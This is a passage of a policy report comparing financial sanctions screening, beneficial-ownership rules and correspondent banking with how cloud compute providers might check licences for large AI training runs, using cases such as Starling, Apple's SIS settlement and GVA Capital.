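Starling had to review its past screening because it had been checking customers against only a small part of the British sanctions list. Since July 2017, a wrong setting had limited the comparison to listed people with UK citizenship or residence, which left 39 of the 3,088 people on the list. The FCA had told Starling in March 2021 that the bank was checking only for listed people with known links to Britain, contrary to its own policy. Starling traced the fault only in January 2023, when a review showed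 that the system had produced no sanctions alerts for individual customers in seven months.

Nobody had noticed the lack of alerts because Starling had no regular reports on their number. The FCA also found no record that the bank had ever tested the system's settings. Running one listed name with no British connection through the software would have exposed the error. The bank rescreened customers only every 14 days, a schedule it had kept from when it was much smaller, and screened new ones only after accepting them. It screened only some of its international payments, using a tool meant for screening customers. At least one listed person opened an account. The FCA fined Starling £29 million for these failings and for opening more than 54,000 accounts for higher-risk customers after agreeing not to.

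Apple is not a bank, but as a US company it has the same duty to freeze a listed party's property. In February 2015 OFAC listed SIS d.o.o., a Slovenian software company that sold apps through Apple's App Store, as a significant foreign narcotics trafficker. Apple had the full list and screened its developers that same day, but missed SIS. OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019) reports Apple's explanation that its tool failed to match "SIS DOO" in its own records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list ("d.o.o." is the Slovenian equivalent of "Ltd").

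Poor cleaning can cause software that uses edit distance to miss a match. If the software treats capitals and small letters as different characters, the two versions of the name are only 40 percent similar. Converting both to lower case raises the score to 70 percent, still below a cut-off of 80. Removing the full stops as well makes them identical.

Apple had two other chances to identify SIS. The company's address in Apple's records matched the one OFAC had published, but Apple did not act on the match. SIS's majority owner, whom OFAC had listed on the same day as the company, appeared in Apple's records as an account administrator, but Apple screened only people registered as developers. Meanwhile, SIS transferred its apps to two other companies, one of them founded days after the listing.

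Apple found SIS in February 2017 after improving its tool, but kept paying one of the two companies for months. It made 47 payments linked to the blocked apps and settled with OFAC for $466,912. It then changed the tool to handle capitals, spelling variations and the company suffixes used in different countries, and began screening the people and banks that receive developers' money.

### Looking up a training licence

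A compute provider could avoid most of these matching problems, because a register of training licences can give every licence a unique number, which the provider could check for an exact match. OFAC's search tool already matches ID numbers exactly, while using fuzzy matching for names.

Exact matching needs consistently formatted data, however. OFAC advises users to search for an ID number both with and without its punctuation, so a stray hyphen can cause the same trouble as the full stops in "d.o.o.". A new register could prevent this with a fixed format and a check digit, like the last digit of a bank card number, which catches most typing errors. If the register had 1,000 valid licences with random 12-digit numbers, a made-up number would have a one in a billion chance of being valid. A typing error would usually lead to a refusal, and the developer would complain at once, whereas a misspelled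 name on a payment can let a listed person through unnoticed.

A developer could copy a rival's licence number, which would pass an exact search. The register should therefore also give the holder's company registration number, for the provider to compare with that of the customer it has verified. OFAC had published SIS's registration number along with its name and address, and Apple could have matched the number exactly if it had collected it. The provider would still need fuzzy matching for its ordinary sanctions checks, since US providers may not serve anyone on the SDN list.

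A compute provider could easily fail in the way Starling did. If it keeps its own copy of the register and some valid licences are missing, the developers it turns away will complain. But if the copy still lists a licence that the regulator has withdrawn, the developer has no reason to mention it. Checking the live register before each large job would be safer, and the regulator could test providers with dummy licences that it has withdrawn.

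False alerts would come mainly from deciding which jobs need a licence. If a provider examined 1,000,000 jobs to find 10 unlicensed training runs, with the same error rates as in the bank example, it would get about 5,000 false alerts. But it can first exclude every job far too small to reach the licence threshold, and few customers rent enough chips to come close.

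## Blacklists compared with licences that must be shown first

A compute provider could search a sanctions list and a licence register with much the same software. The provider may serve a customer who is missing from the sanctions list, but it must refuse a customer who needs a licence and is missing from the register.

Let L be the set of listed parties and V the set of valid licences. The two rules are then:

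- Blacklist rule: serve customer c unless c is in L.
- Default-deny rule: refuse customer c's job j unless a licence in V covers both c and j.

Under a blacklist, the government has to make a case against a customer before it can stop them. Customers don't have to prove that they are unlisted, and they have no official way to do so, since OFAC publishes no "safe list" and issues no certificates that a firm is absent from its lists. A default-deny rule instead requires customers to make the case for being allowed to proceed. For example, the campaign group ControlAI proposes requiring a licence for training above 10^25 FLOP, and applicants would have to present detailed plans for reducing the risks.

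A bill that the AI developer Anthropic drafted in 2026 puts the burden on the government instead. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), officials could prohibit a model's release or use only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic agreed to rewrite part of the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

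| | Blacklist rule | Default-deny rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to make a case | The government, before listing someone | The customer, before starting |
| What happens to an unknown party | The provider serves them | The provider refuses them |
| More likely error | Serving someone dangerous | Refusing someone harmless |

### An invented customer book

Suppose a compute provider has six customers and the licence threshold is 10^26 FLOP. One customer is a shell company registered three weeks ago, whose owners want to train a model that no regulator would license. Another is an honest developer whose licence application is two months late through no fault of its own.

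| Customer | Size of job (FLOP) | Blacklist only | Licence above threshold only | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established developer with a licence | 3 × 10^26 | Serve | Serve | Serve |
| Honest developer, licence delayed | 2 × 10^26 | Serve | Refuse | Refuse |
| New shell company, no licence | 2 × 10^26 | Serve | Refuse | Refuse |
| Arms dealer on the SDN list, no licence | 2 × 10^26 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
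| Another listed arms dealer | 10^22 | Refuse | Serve | Refuse |
| University group | 10^23 | Serve | Serve | Serve |

The blacklist's only error is letting the shell company through. The licence rule stops the shell company, but it also turns away the honest developer and lets through the second arms dealer, whose job is too small to need a licence. With both rules in force, the only error left is turning away the honest developer.

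The shell company passes the blacklist because it is new, and officials can list only companies they know about. If they list it, its owners can register another. Some rules extend a listing to companies that the listed party owns, but these rules help only if the provider knows who the owners are, and governments can suspend them. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended the Entity List to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed ones. It then suspended the change from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 as part of a trade deal with China (International Trade Insights, 2025).

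Registering another company would not help under the licence rule, because the new company would have no licence either. The owners would have to deceive the licensing authority or take control of a company that already had a licence. Deceiving the authority is probably harder than deceiving a cloud company's sales department, since officials can demand ownership papers and take weeks to check them.

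### Embargoes and OFAC licences

Sanctions law already has default-deny rules. OFAC bars US persons from most kinds of business with Cuba, Iran, North Korea and three regions of Ukraine (Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk). The eCFR's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2012) prohibit supplying Iran with "any goods, technology, or services" unless authorised. An American company therefore needs permission to sell an oven to a baker in Shiraz, Iran, even if she is on no sanctions list.

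OFAC gives that permission in two forms. A general licence is a published rule that anyone can use without applying, if the transaction meets its conditions. A specific licence is a document that OFAC issues to a particular applicant, usually for a limited time. The federal rule, as reproduced on the legal reference site FindLaw, says a prohibited transaction that no general licence covers may go ahead "only under specific license".

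One of the general licences for Iran lets American companies provide cloud services that support chat, email, video calls, online learning and similar uses. It does not cover hosting the websites of commercial companies in Iran, or most services that the provider has reason to know are for the Iranian government. An American provider could therefore host a messaging app for people in Tehran, but would seem to need a specific licence to rent thousands of chips to a Tehran company for a training run. Chinese companies face a narrower default-deny rule. Since 19 November 2026, the US has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide Chinese companies with "significant" computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

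General licences also help correct over-refusal. A ban on nearly all dealings stops aid deliveries too. In December 2022 the UN Security Council exempted humanitarian aid from its asset freezes, and OFAC then issued or amended general licences for charities, international organisations, and supplies of food and medicine. Aid groups that met the conditions no longer had to apply case by case. An AI regulator could issue similar licences for low-risk work, such as repeating an approved run with minor changes.

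### How a bank decides whether a licence covers a payment

According to the manual for US bank examiners, FFIEC's *Office of Foreign Assets Control*, a bank whose customer claims to have a specific licence should verify that the transaction fits the licence's terms, including its dates, and may want to keep a copy. OFAC has an online portal for checking that a specific licence is genuine. A general licence has no document to authenticate, so the bank compares the payment with the published conditions.

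The bank also has to consider what the money is for. Under the Iran rules, an American bank may process a transfer that is a normal and necessary part of a transaction OFAC has licensed, as long as the transfer does not debit or credit an Iranian account. If OFAC licensed the sale of an oven to the baker in Shiraz, the bank could process her payment for the oven, but the licence would not cover an unrelated payment between the same two parties.

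The bank often cannot verify the purpose of a transfer. Suppose the baker's daughter in Los Angeles wants to send her mother $2,000. A general licence allows personal, noncommercial gifts of money to people in Iran, but excludes funds for a business, even a family-owned one. The bank may rely on the daughter's word that the transfer meets the conditions, unless it knows or has "reason to know" otherwise, according to the text on FindLaw. If she writes "for the bakery's new oven" on the payment form, the bank has reason to know that the transfer does not qualify. OFAC applies a similar standard to the aid licences. The bank may reasonably rely on information it gets in the ordinary course of business, and need not investigate every charity's work in the field.

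A compute provider could check a training licence the way a bank checks a specific licence, by comparing the developer's identity, the size of the run and the dates with the register. It would rely more on the customer's word when the customer claims not to need a licence, for instance because the chips will only run a finished model. A "reason to know" standard would let the provider accept this claim until its own usage data suggested otherwise. But the stakes are higher than with the baker's $2,000, and a large customer has more to gain from lying. It would be sensible to require the largest customers to sign a declaration, with penalties for false statements, and to require the provider to compare it with their actual use of the chips.

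### The provider must first recognise a large run

Embargoes and the SDN list both cover payments of any size. The threshold for a training licence is in effect a general licence for every smaller run, and the provider has to decide whether each job meets the conditions of that licence.

If the provider mistakes a large training run for a smaller job, or for inference, it won't ask for the licence. It will then check the customer only against the blacklist, which a shell company can pass. If a provider recognised 90 percent of the runs above the threshold, about one unlicensed run in ten would escape the licence check, however accurate the register was. The share would probably be higher among developers trying to hide, since they could split a run between accounts or disguise it as other work.

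One response is to put the burden of proof on the customer before anyone has classified the job. Any customer renting enough chips to reach the threshold within, say, six months would have to show either a licence or evidence that it did not need one. This rule would not affect most customers. A customer with 1,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, could not reach 10^26 FLOP in three years even at full speed. But the rule would affect companies that run popular chatbots on very large numbers of chips, and some of them would face delays over work that was never meant to need a licence.

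### The case against licensing

If the developer with 20,000 chips from the earlier example pays $2 an hour for each chip, the 145-day run costs about $139 million, and each day of waiting with the chips already reserved costs $960,000. A 30-day delay would add about $29 million, or a fifth of the cost of the run. Thirty days is a reasonable assumption, because Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, set up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government up to thirty days' access to a model before release, according to Sen's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*.

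An established company can apply for a licence months ahead and use its chips for other work while it waits. A newcomer with one model and one compute reservation may run out of money in that time, so the same wait can favour established companies even if officials treat every applicant alike. The newcomer also has fewer lawyers to handle the application.

The threshold could make this worse over time. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes the venture capitalist David Sacks's warning that Anthropic's draft bill, with its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". ControlAI's proposed training licence uses the same threshold, though Sacks was not discussing a licence. The developer with 20,000 chips would reach that threshold in about two weeks, and faster chips will let smaller companies reach it too.

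Officials may also refuse licences too often, because people will blame a regulator for a disaster that follows an approved run but rarely hear about a useful model that nobody was allowed to train. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) questions a proposal that developers should evaluate their internal models before using them to build new ones, asking who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough. A licensing authority would have to answer both questions before the model existed, with less evidence.

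Supporters of oversight reply that few customers would be affected. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that British and American competition authorities were already looking into the ties between AI developers and cloud companies. They still expected their proposals to have a limited effect on competition, because these would apply only to very large providers and to customers whose workloads cost at least tens of millions of dollars. A 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group ARI similarly covers only "a handful of well-resourced frontier developers" and uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

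This is a good answer to the worry that licensing would burden ordinary companies. It is less convincing on competition, because the few companies affected would include the newcomers most likely to challenge the leaders. The number of companies affected also stays small only if the threshold rises as computing gets cheaper. The FRONTIER Act would let officials adjust its threshold by rule (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). But if they raise it while training methods become more efficient, they could exempt models as dangerous as those they meant to cover.

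Much of the disagreement comes down to how likely and how harmful a dangerous run is. Let p be the probability that an unknown customer's run is dangerous, H the harm it would do, and D the cost of delaying a harmless run. If the licensing process stops every dangerous run and only delays the others, refusing unlicensed customers is better on average when:

p × H > (1 − p) × D, or equivalently p > D / (D + H)

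If a delay costs $29 million and the harm would be $1 billion, the break-even probability is about 2.8 percent. If the harm would be $100 billion, the probability falls to about 0.03 percent. Lorica, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe "on the low side", could reasonably reject a licence that someone more worried would accept. The formula also helps explain why banks let unknown parties through. In the earlier screening example, only 10 payments in a million involved a listed party, so refusing everyone unknown would make sense only if a bad payment did about 100,000 times as much harm as refusing a good one.

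A formal licence might also replace informal approval. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that Trump's voluntary system already amounts to "a de facto licensing regime". Sen reports that within a few weeks the government had used it to influence the release terms of two of the most powerful models. Published criteria and deadlines could be fairer to newcomers than private negotiations with officials, and would give compute providers something definite to check.

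### Using both rules

American companies already have to apply both kinds of rule to Iran. The general licence for cloud services does not cover blocked persons, so a provider must still screen its users against the SDN list. A licence under another law does not authorise anything the Iran rules forbid. Compute providers could work the same way, screening every customer whatever the size of the job and requiring a licence for runs above the threshold. If OFAC listed a developer that already had a training licence, the provider would have to stop serving it.

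To help the honest developer with the late application, the law could split licensing into two stages. The regulator could do the slowest part in advance, checking a developer's owners, security and safety procedures, and then decide quickly on each run. New companies would still wait longer than established ones for their first licence, but they could complete the first stage before reserving any chips, so they would not be paying for idle ones in the meantime. This would be safer than granting a licence automatically when the regulator misses a deadline, much as the UN's 1267 committee lists a name unless a member objects in time. Under that rule, an understaffed regulator would approve runs that nobody had examined, perhaps including the shell company's.

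## Finding out who is behind a customer

Rules that extend a listing to companies the listed party owns could catch some shell companies like the one in the invented customer book. To apply them, a bank has to know a company's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it.

### The 50 Percent Rule as a calculation

Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, a company is blocked if blocked persons together own 50 percent or more of it, directly or through other companies. The company's own name need not appear on the SDN list. A bank with complete ownership data could apply the rule like this:

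1. Start with the set of all blocked persons on the SDN list.
2. For each company outside the set, add up the stakes that members of the set hold in it directly.
3. If the total is 50 percent or more, put the company in the set.
4. Repeat until a complete pass adds no new company.

Once a company is in the set, its whole stake in the next company counts. OFAC explained indirect ownership with five examples, and in each of them X is a blocked person.

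| Who owns what | Blocked stake in the last company | Result | X's share if multiplied along the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| X owns 50% of A; A owns 50% of B | 50% | B is blocked | 25% |
| X owns 50% of A and 50% of B; each owns 25% of C | 25% + 25% | C is blocked | 25% |
| X owns 50% of A and 10% of B; A owns 40% of B | 10% + 40% | B is blocked | 30% |
| X owns 50% of A and 25% of B; each owns 25% of C | 25% | C is not blocked | 18.75% |
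| X owns 25% of A and 25% of B; each owns 50% of C | 0% | C is not blocked | 25% |

The last column shows how much of the last company's profits would reach X if every company paid out everything it earned. OFAC's test does not use this figure. X's share is 25 percent in the first, second and fifth examples, but the last company is blocked only in the first two. In the fifth, X owns too little of A or B for either to be blocked, so their stakes in C are not counted. The rule can also block companies far down a chain of ownership. If X owned half of a company that owned half of another, and so on through four companies, the fourth would be blocked even though X's share of its profits would be about 6 percent.

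Until August 2014 OFAC looked at each blocked owner separately. It now adds their stakes together, so a company is blocked if two blocked persons own 25 percent each (Crowell & Moring, *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership*). Without this rule, two blocked partners could keep their company from being blocked by taking 49 percent each and giving the last 2 percent to a friend. The sum includes owners listed under different sanctions programmes, so the stakes of a Russian official and a drug trafficker count together even if the two have no connection. The EU also adds stakes together whether or not the owners are acting in concert (DLA Piper, 2024). A bank can add percentages but is unlikely to discover a private agreement between owners, which is a reason for the rule even though it may seem harsh on the other shareholders.

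### Control without ownership

The American rule counts only ownership. If a listed man owns 40 percent of a company and chooses its whole board, the company is not automatically blocked. OFAC can still list it by name, and warns US persons to be careful in the meantime. For instance, they may not sign a contract with the company if the listed man signs it for the company. Some sanctions on governments also count control, such as the Iran rules, which treat companies that the Iranian government controls as part of that government.

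An ownership test is probably attractive mainly because two banks with the same shareholder register will get the same answer, whereas they could easily disagree about who really runs a company. But a listed person can also use the test to work out exactly how many shares to sell so that the company is no longer covered.

European banks must also consider who controls a company. Guidance issued by the Council of the EU in July 2024 treats a company as owned by a listed person who holds 50 percent or more of it. The 2018 version had set the threshold at more than 50 percent, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The guidance also gives eight signs of control. Any one of them creates a presumption of control, which the company can try to rebut. They include the power to appoint most of the board, the right to use all or part of the company's assets, and dominant influence in practice, including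 through a front company.

The Council also describes situations that should make a bank investigate further. A listed person might own 40 percent of the shares while the other owners have 10 percent each, or might have sold the company to its managers with an option to buy it back cheaply. The person might also have sold shares to a relative just before being listed, and even a small sale matters if it took their stake below the threshold. Under the American rule, however, such a sale generally does free the company from sanctions if it is genuine and completed outside US jurisdiction.

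Under Britain's Russia regulations, a listed person owns or controls a company if they hold more than 50 percent of the shares or votes, can appoint most of the board, or could reasonably be expected to get the company to do as they wish. British officials do not normally add up the stakes of separate listed owners unless they have a joint arrangement. A company in which two unconnected listed people each hold 30 percent would therefore be blocked under American rules but perhaps not under British ones.

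The last part of the British test is very broad. In a dispute between the Mints family and a Russian bank, the English Court of Appeal remarked in October 2023 that, on a literal reading, President Putin might control every company in Russia. The government responded with guidance saying that it does not presume this. A control test catches arrangements that an ownership test misses, but someone has to decide how much influence counts as control, and a bank clerk with a payment waiting is badly placed to make that decision.

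### What a bank knows about its customers' owners

The calculation needs accurate ownership data, but American law requires banks to collect fairly little of it. When a company becomes a customer, the bank must identify each person who owns 25 percent or more of it, plus one person who runs it, such as the chief executive. The bank may generally rely on the company's answers unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on them.

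Suppose three sanctioned brothers each own 20 percent of a trading company, and a manager who is not sanctioned runs it. The bank has no duty to identify any of the brothers, since none owns 25 percent. But together they own 60 percent, so the company is blocked, and OFAC can penalise the bank for serving it. For this reason, many banks ask higher-risk customers about stakes of 10 percent or more, though five owners with just under 10 percent each could still own almost half the company without being identified.

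A government register of company owners could provide a check on what customers say. Congress created one in the Corporate Transparency Act, passed in January 2021, and companies began reporting their owners to the Treasury in January 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, including new Delaware shell companies, the sort of customer for which a register would be most useful. Foreign companies registered to do business in the country still have to report, but need not name American owners.

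The register would not have helped compute providers much in any case. Banks could consult it with the customer's consent, but it was closed to the public and to cloud companies. Britain's register of people with significant control is public, so a provider can look up a British customer there in minutes. But it covers only stakes above 25 percent, so it would not list the three brothers either.

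### The Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule

The Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign parties, long had no equivalent of the 50 Percent Rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the list, instead asked whether a company was "legally distinct" from the listed one. The restrictions therefore covered a listed company's branches, even under another name, but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries.

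The September 2025 rule that extended the list to such companies, known as the Affiliates Rule, adds together the stakes of several listed owners, as OFAC does (Federal Register, 2025). The strictest of the owners' restrictions then applies to the company. BIS copied OFAC's 50 percent threshold, expecting exporters to reuse the checks they already made for sanctions, but invited comments on whether the threshold should be lower.

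The rule put the work of tracing owners on the exporter, who would be liable even for an honest mistake. It also dealt with missing information better than the 50 Percent Rule does. If an exporter knew that a listed firm owned part of a customer but could not find out how much, it had to determine the share, apply for a licence or find an exception before shipping. A large minority stake or a shared board member was a warning sign that called for further checks. BIS acknowledged that the government's combined screening list would no longer include everyone the rule restricted.

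The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS (2025) suspended it for a year under the trade deal with China. *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, by Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025) of the law firm Skadden, warned that the rule would return automatically unless BIS acted, and advised companies to use the time to fill gaps in their ownership records. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then moved the end of the suspension to 10 January 2027. At the same time, China extended the suspension of its own restrictions on certain American companies by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026).

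As of early December 2026, the old "legally distinct" standard applies, and the Affiliates Rule will return in January unless BIS extends the suspension again. A company could hardly build a reliable compliance system around a rule that depends on the next round of trade talks, so a training licence scheme would do better to put its ownership test in the statute.

A different test for advanced AI chips has stayed in force throughout. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters need a licence if the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the customer is. A Dubai subsidiary of a Chinese parent is covered even if neither company is on any list. Exporters can use this test to identify the company at the top of a corporate group, but not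 a listed person with a minority stake in an otherwise acceptable company.

### The GVA Capital case

In June 2025 OFAC imposed a penalty of $215,988,868 on GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, for managing an investment for the Russian billionaire Suleiman Kerimov. The enforcement release (OFAC, 2025) describes a case in which the names and ownership percentages on paper were misleading about who was behind the investment.

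GVA's senior managers visited Kerimov at his estate in France in 2016 to interest him in an American company. He agreed to invest $20 million, and GVA dealt with his nephew, Nariman Gadzhiev, on the details. The money came from Prosperity Investments, a partnership in Guernsey, and went into a Delaware company that GVA had set up for the investment. Prosperity's ultimate owner was Heritage Trust, a Delaware trust formed in 2017 to hold Kerimov's American assets.

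OFAC listed Kerimov in April 2018. GVA asked for a legal opinion, and the lawyers concluded that Prosperity was not blocked because no listed person nominally owned 50 percent of it. OFAC says this was wrong because Kerimov kept a property interest in Prosperity through the trust. The lawyers also warned GVA that no sale of the shares could involve Kerimov, even indirectly. Seven months later, GVA signed an agreement moving the investment from Prosperity to another company under the same trust. It consulted the nephew when it tried to sell the investment in 2019 and 2020. In 2021 it tried to distribute the shares, which were then worth up to $436 million.

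Screening would not have flagged the names GVA was dealing with, because Prosperity, the second company and the trust were not on the SDN list, and OFAC did not list Gadzhiev until November 2022. The case was easy for OFAC because GVA's managers had met the real investor. Property can be blocked even when the 50 Percent Rule doesn't apply, because US sanctions cover any interest a listed person has in it. A firm that knows about such an interest can't rely on a shareholder register that leaves it out.

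A bank or compute provider that had not been flown to Kerimov's house to meet him would have found it much harder to tell that he was behind the customer. It would have seen an offshore partnership, a trust and an American trustee. OFAC sensibly advises firms to consider control and influence as well as formal ownership, but this is harder to do when they have never met the person behind the customer.

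### Four parties behind a training run

Suppose a start-up in Singapore rents chips for a training run above the licence threshold. A holding company in Dubai owns 70 percent of the start-up. A businessman on a sanctions list has lent it $140 million to pay for the run, and a foreign arms maker has a contract to receive a copy of the trained weights.

| Party | Role | Would an ownership rule find them? | What else might reveal them |
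|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Account holder | No need, since the provider verifies its identity | Registration papers |
| Holding company | Parent | Yes, if the ownership records are true | Group accounts |
| Businessman | Funder | No, because a loan gives him no shares | Loan agreement, source of payments |
| Arms maker | Recipient of the model | No | Delivery contract |

The ownership rule reveals only the parent, although the businessman made the run possible and the arms maker will be able to use the result. Funders who do buy shares can also stay well below half. Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest backers, held roughly 27 percent of the company after its restructuring in October 2025, so it would not have counted as OpenAI's parent under a 50 percent rule.

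Sanctions law could still apply to the businessman. An American provider may not supply services for the benefit of a blocked person, and OFAC would probably argue that he had an interest in the training run or the model. But the provider would first have to find out about the loan. The EU's control test might apply to the arms maker if it were listed and had a right to use the start-up's assets, since the weights would be the start-up's most valuable asset. Nobody seems to have tested that argument on an AI model.

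American export law has recently moved closer to regulating computing power according to who benefits from it. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule of 19 November on data centres that serve Chinese companies, covers computing power supplied "to or for" those companies. The word "for" could cover an arrangement in which one company rents the chips and a Chinese company gets the benefit. Data centres must also look into direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster note that the same rule formally abolished the export-control category for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025. The US therefore no longer has a specific control on handing over the finished model.

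A licensing authority can find the funder and the recipient more easily than a compute provider can. It could require applicants to name every owner with more than, say, 10 percent, everyone paying for a substantial part of the run, and everyone who will receive the weights. Officials could also read the contracts and apply a control test. The provider would then have a narrower job. If a company that the licence does not mention starts paying the start-up's bills, the provider should ask why, and stop the run if it gets no good answer. The provider would find it harder to check who receives the weights, because they can be transferred months after the run and far from its data centre.

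This still depends on applicants telling the truth. A false statement would at least give the authority a reason to withdraw the licence without proving who owned what. If the customer is a reseller, the provider may not even know who is using the chips.

### Adding up compute across affiliates

A company can also stay below the licence threshold of 10^26 FLOP by spreading its computing across affiliates. If a parent company has three affiliates that each use 4 × 10^25 FLOP, each is below the threshold, but their total is 1.2 × 10^26. Each affiliate would need about 58 days on the 20,000 chips in the earlier example.

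| Affiliate | Who owns it | Group's stake | Compute used (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Parent 100% | 100% | 4 × 10^25 |
| B | Parent 60% | 60% | 4 × 10^25 |
| C | Parent 30%, A 25% | 55% | 4 × 10^25 |
| Total | | | 1.2 × 10^26 |

No affiliate needs a licence if the provider counts each one separately. If it applies the 50 percent calculation to the parent, all three belong to one group that is 20 percent over the threshold.

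The weakness is the same as in sanctions. If A sells 10 percent of C to a friendly investor, the group's stake in C falls to 45 percent and C no longer counts as part of the group. The group's total is then 8 × 10^25 and nobody needs a licence, although the companies, chips and work haven't changed.

Adding up compute by owner can also overstate the size of a training run. If the three affiliates are training separate models, for example for translation, drug design and weather forecasting, the largest run is 4 × 10^25 and no model has crossed the threshold. But if A trains a model and passes the weights to B and then to C for further training, that model has received 1.2 × 10^26, whoever owns C. The law should therefore define a run by the model and count all the training that model receives. However, a provider can see how much compute each company uses but usually not whether their work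 goes into one model.

The group total would work best as a reason to ask questions. When a group crosses 10^26 FLOP, the provider could also require its signed declaration to list the models it used the computing for, and would ask for a licence if any of them is over the threshold. The total would need to cover a limited period, such as a year, and should leave out inference as far as possible. A group that kept those 20,000 chips busy would use about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP a year, even if it never trained a large model.

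Officials already add up computing power under the November rule, which applies above a certain total processing performance (a measure of how powerful the chips are). Morrison Foerster explain that this total can include several data centres if a network links them into a single system, so an operator can't escape the rule by spreading connected chips across several buildings. However, the total measures chip capacity at a given time, whereas a training licence would depend on the operations used over weeks or months.

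The three affiliates might also use three different providers, each of which would see only 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Egan and Heim recognised that providers would need to cooperate with one another and with the government to prevent evasion of a compute threshold, and wanted guidance on what providers could share without breaking competition law. It would be simpler for each provider to report large customers to the regulator, which could add up the figures without showing one provider another's customer list. If providers reported every corporate group that used more than 10^25 FLOP in a year, a group trying to exceed 10^26 unnoticed would need at least eleven providers.

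Tracing these groups would take more work than applying the 50 Percent Rule, which starts from names on a sanctions list and follows their holdings downwards. With no such list, the provider would have to start from each large customer and look upwards for a common owner. The regulator could do this once and give every corporate group an ID number, which each affiliate would have to supply when it rented many chips. Joint ventures would need their own rule, since a company that two groups own equally would otherwise count in full towards both totals. If a developer spread the work across companies with no common owner, their group numbers would differ, and the provider would have to rely on signs in the usage data that the accounts were training the same model.

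## Correspondent banks and resold computing power

A cloud company that sells computing power through a reseller may not know which developer is using its chips. Banks have long had a similar problem in correspondent banking, where one bank (the correspondent) makes payments for another (the respondent) without knowing the respondent's customers.

### One payment through three banks

Suppose a furniture maker in Nairobi owes a timber company in Hanoi $80,000. The furniture maker's bank has no American branch, so it keeps a dollar account at a bank in New York. The timber company's bank in Hanoi has an account there too.

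1. The furniture maker tells the Nairobi bank to pay, and the bank takes $80,000 from its account.
2. The Nairobi bank sends the New York bank a payment message over SWIFT, a network that banks use for such instructions.
3. The New York bank screens the message, then moves $80,000 from the Nairobi bank's account to the Hanoi bank's account.
4. The Hanoi bank pays the timber company.

The New York bank sees what the Nairobi bank put in the payment message, which should include the names of the furniture maker and the timber company. It can't see the Nairobi bank's file on the furniture maker, which records its owners and usual business, and it can't tell whether the message leaves something out. If the furniture maker pays another customer of the Nairobi bank, the New York bank sees nothing, because the payment appears only in the Nairobi bank's books.

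The type of message also affects how much the New York bank sees. In a serial payment, the customers' details pass through every bank along with the money. In a cover payment, the Nairobi bank sends those details directly to the Hanoi bank and sends the New York bank a separate instruction to move the money between the two banks. That instruction did not have to name the customers until SWIFT introduced a fuller version in November 2009.

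### What a correspondent has to check

Congress imposed special duties on correspondents in the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001. Section 312 requires an American bank to assess the money-laundering risk of each foreign bank that holds an account with it. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* lists factors the correspondent should consider, including the respondent's markets, the expected use of the account and the quality of supervision in the respondent's home country. The correspondent also reviews the account periodically to check that activity matches the expected use. It has no general duty to investigate the respondent's customers, so the New York bank need not research the furniture maker, but it may have to ask the Nairobi bank about a payment that looks suspicious or might break sanctions.

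The chain can be longer than three banks. A small bank in Uganda with no dollar account might send payments through the Nairobi bank's account in New York. The Ugandan bank is then a nested customer of the New York bank. Nesting is legal and may be a small bank's only way to make dollar payments, but it puts the people behind a payment one step further from the correspondent. The FFIEC lists warning signs, such as payments involving countries where the respondent has no known business, or far more payments than expected.

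A correspondent must find out about nested banks only if the respondent is in a high-risk group. One such group is banks with an offshore licence, which bars them from serving citizens of the country that issued it. With other respondents, the correspondent may choose whether to ask.

The rules on shell banks are stricter. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) writes the detailed regulations and defines a shell bank as a foreign bank with no physical presence in any country (FinCEN, 2011). To have a physical presence, a bank needs a fixed address where it is authorised to operate, at least one full-time employee, business records on site, and a regulator that can inspect it. American banks may not hold accounts for shell banks, except for some affiliates of properly supervised banks. They must also take reasonable steps to ensure that no respondent passes their services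 on to a shell bank.

A correspondent can meet these duties by getting a certificate from the respondent at least every three years. If the correspondent has reason to suspect the certificate is wrong, it must ask the respondent to verify or correct it. If it has no satisfactory answer after 90 days, it must close the account, and nobody can sue it for doing so.

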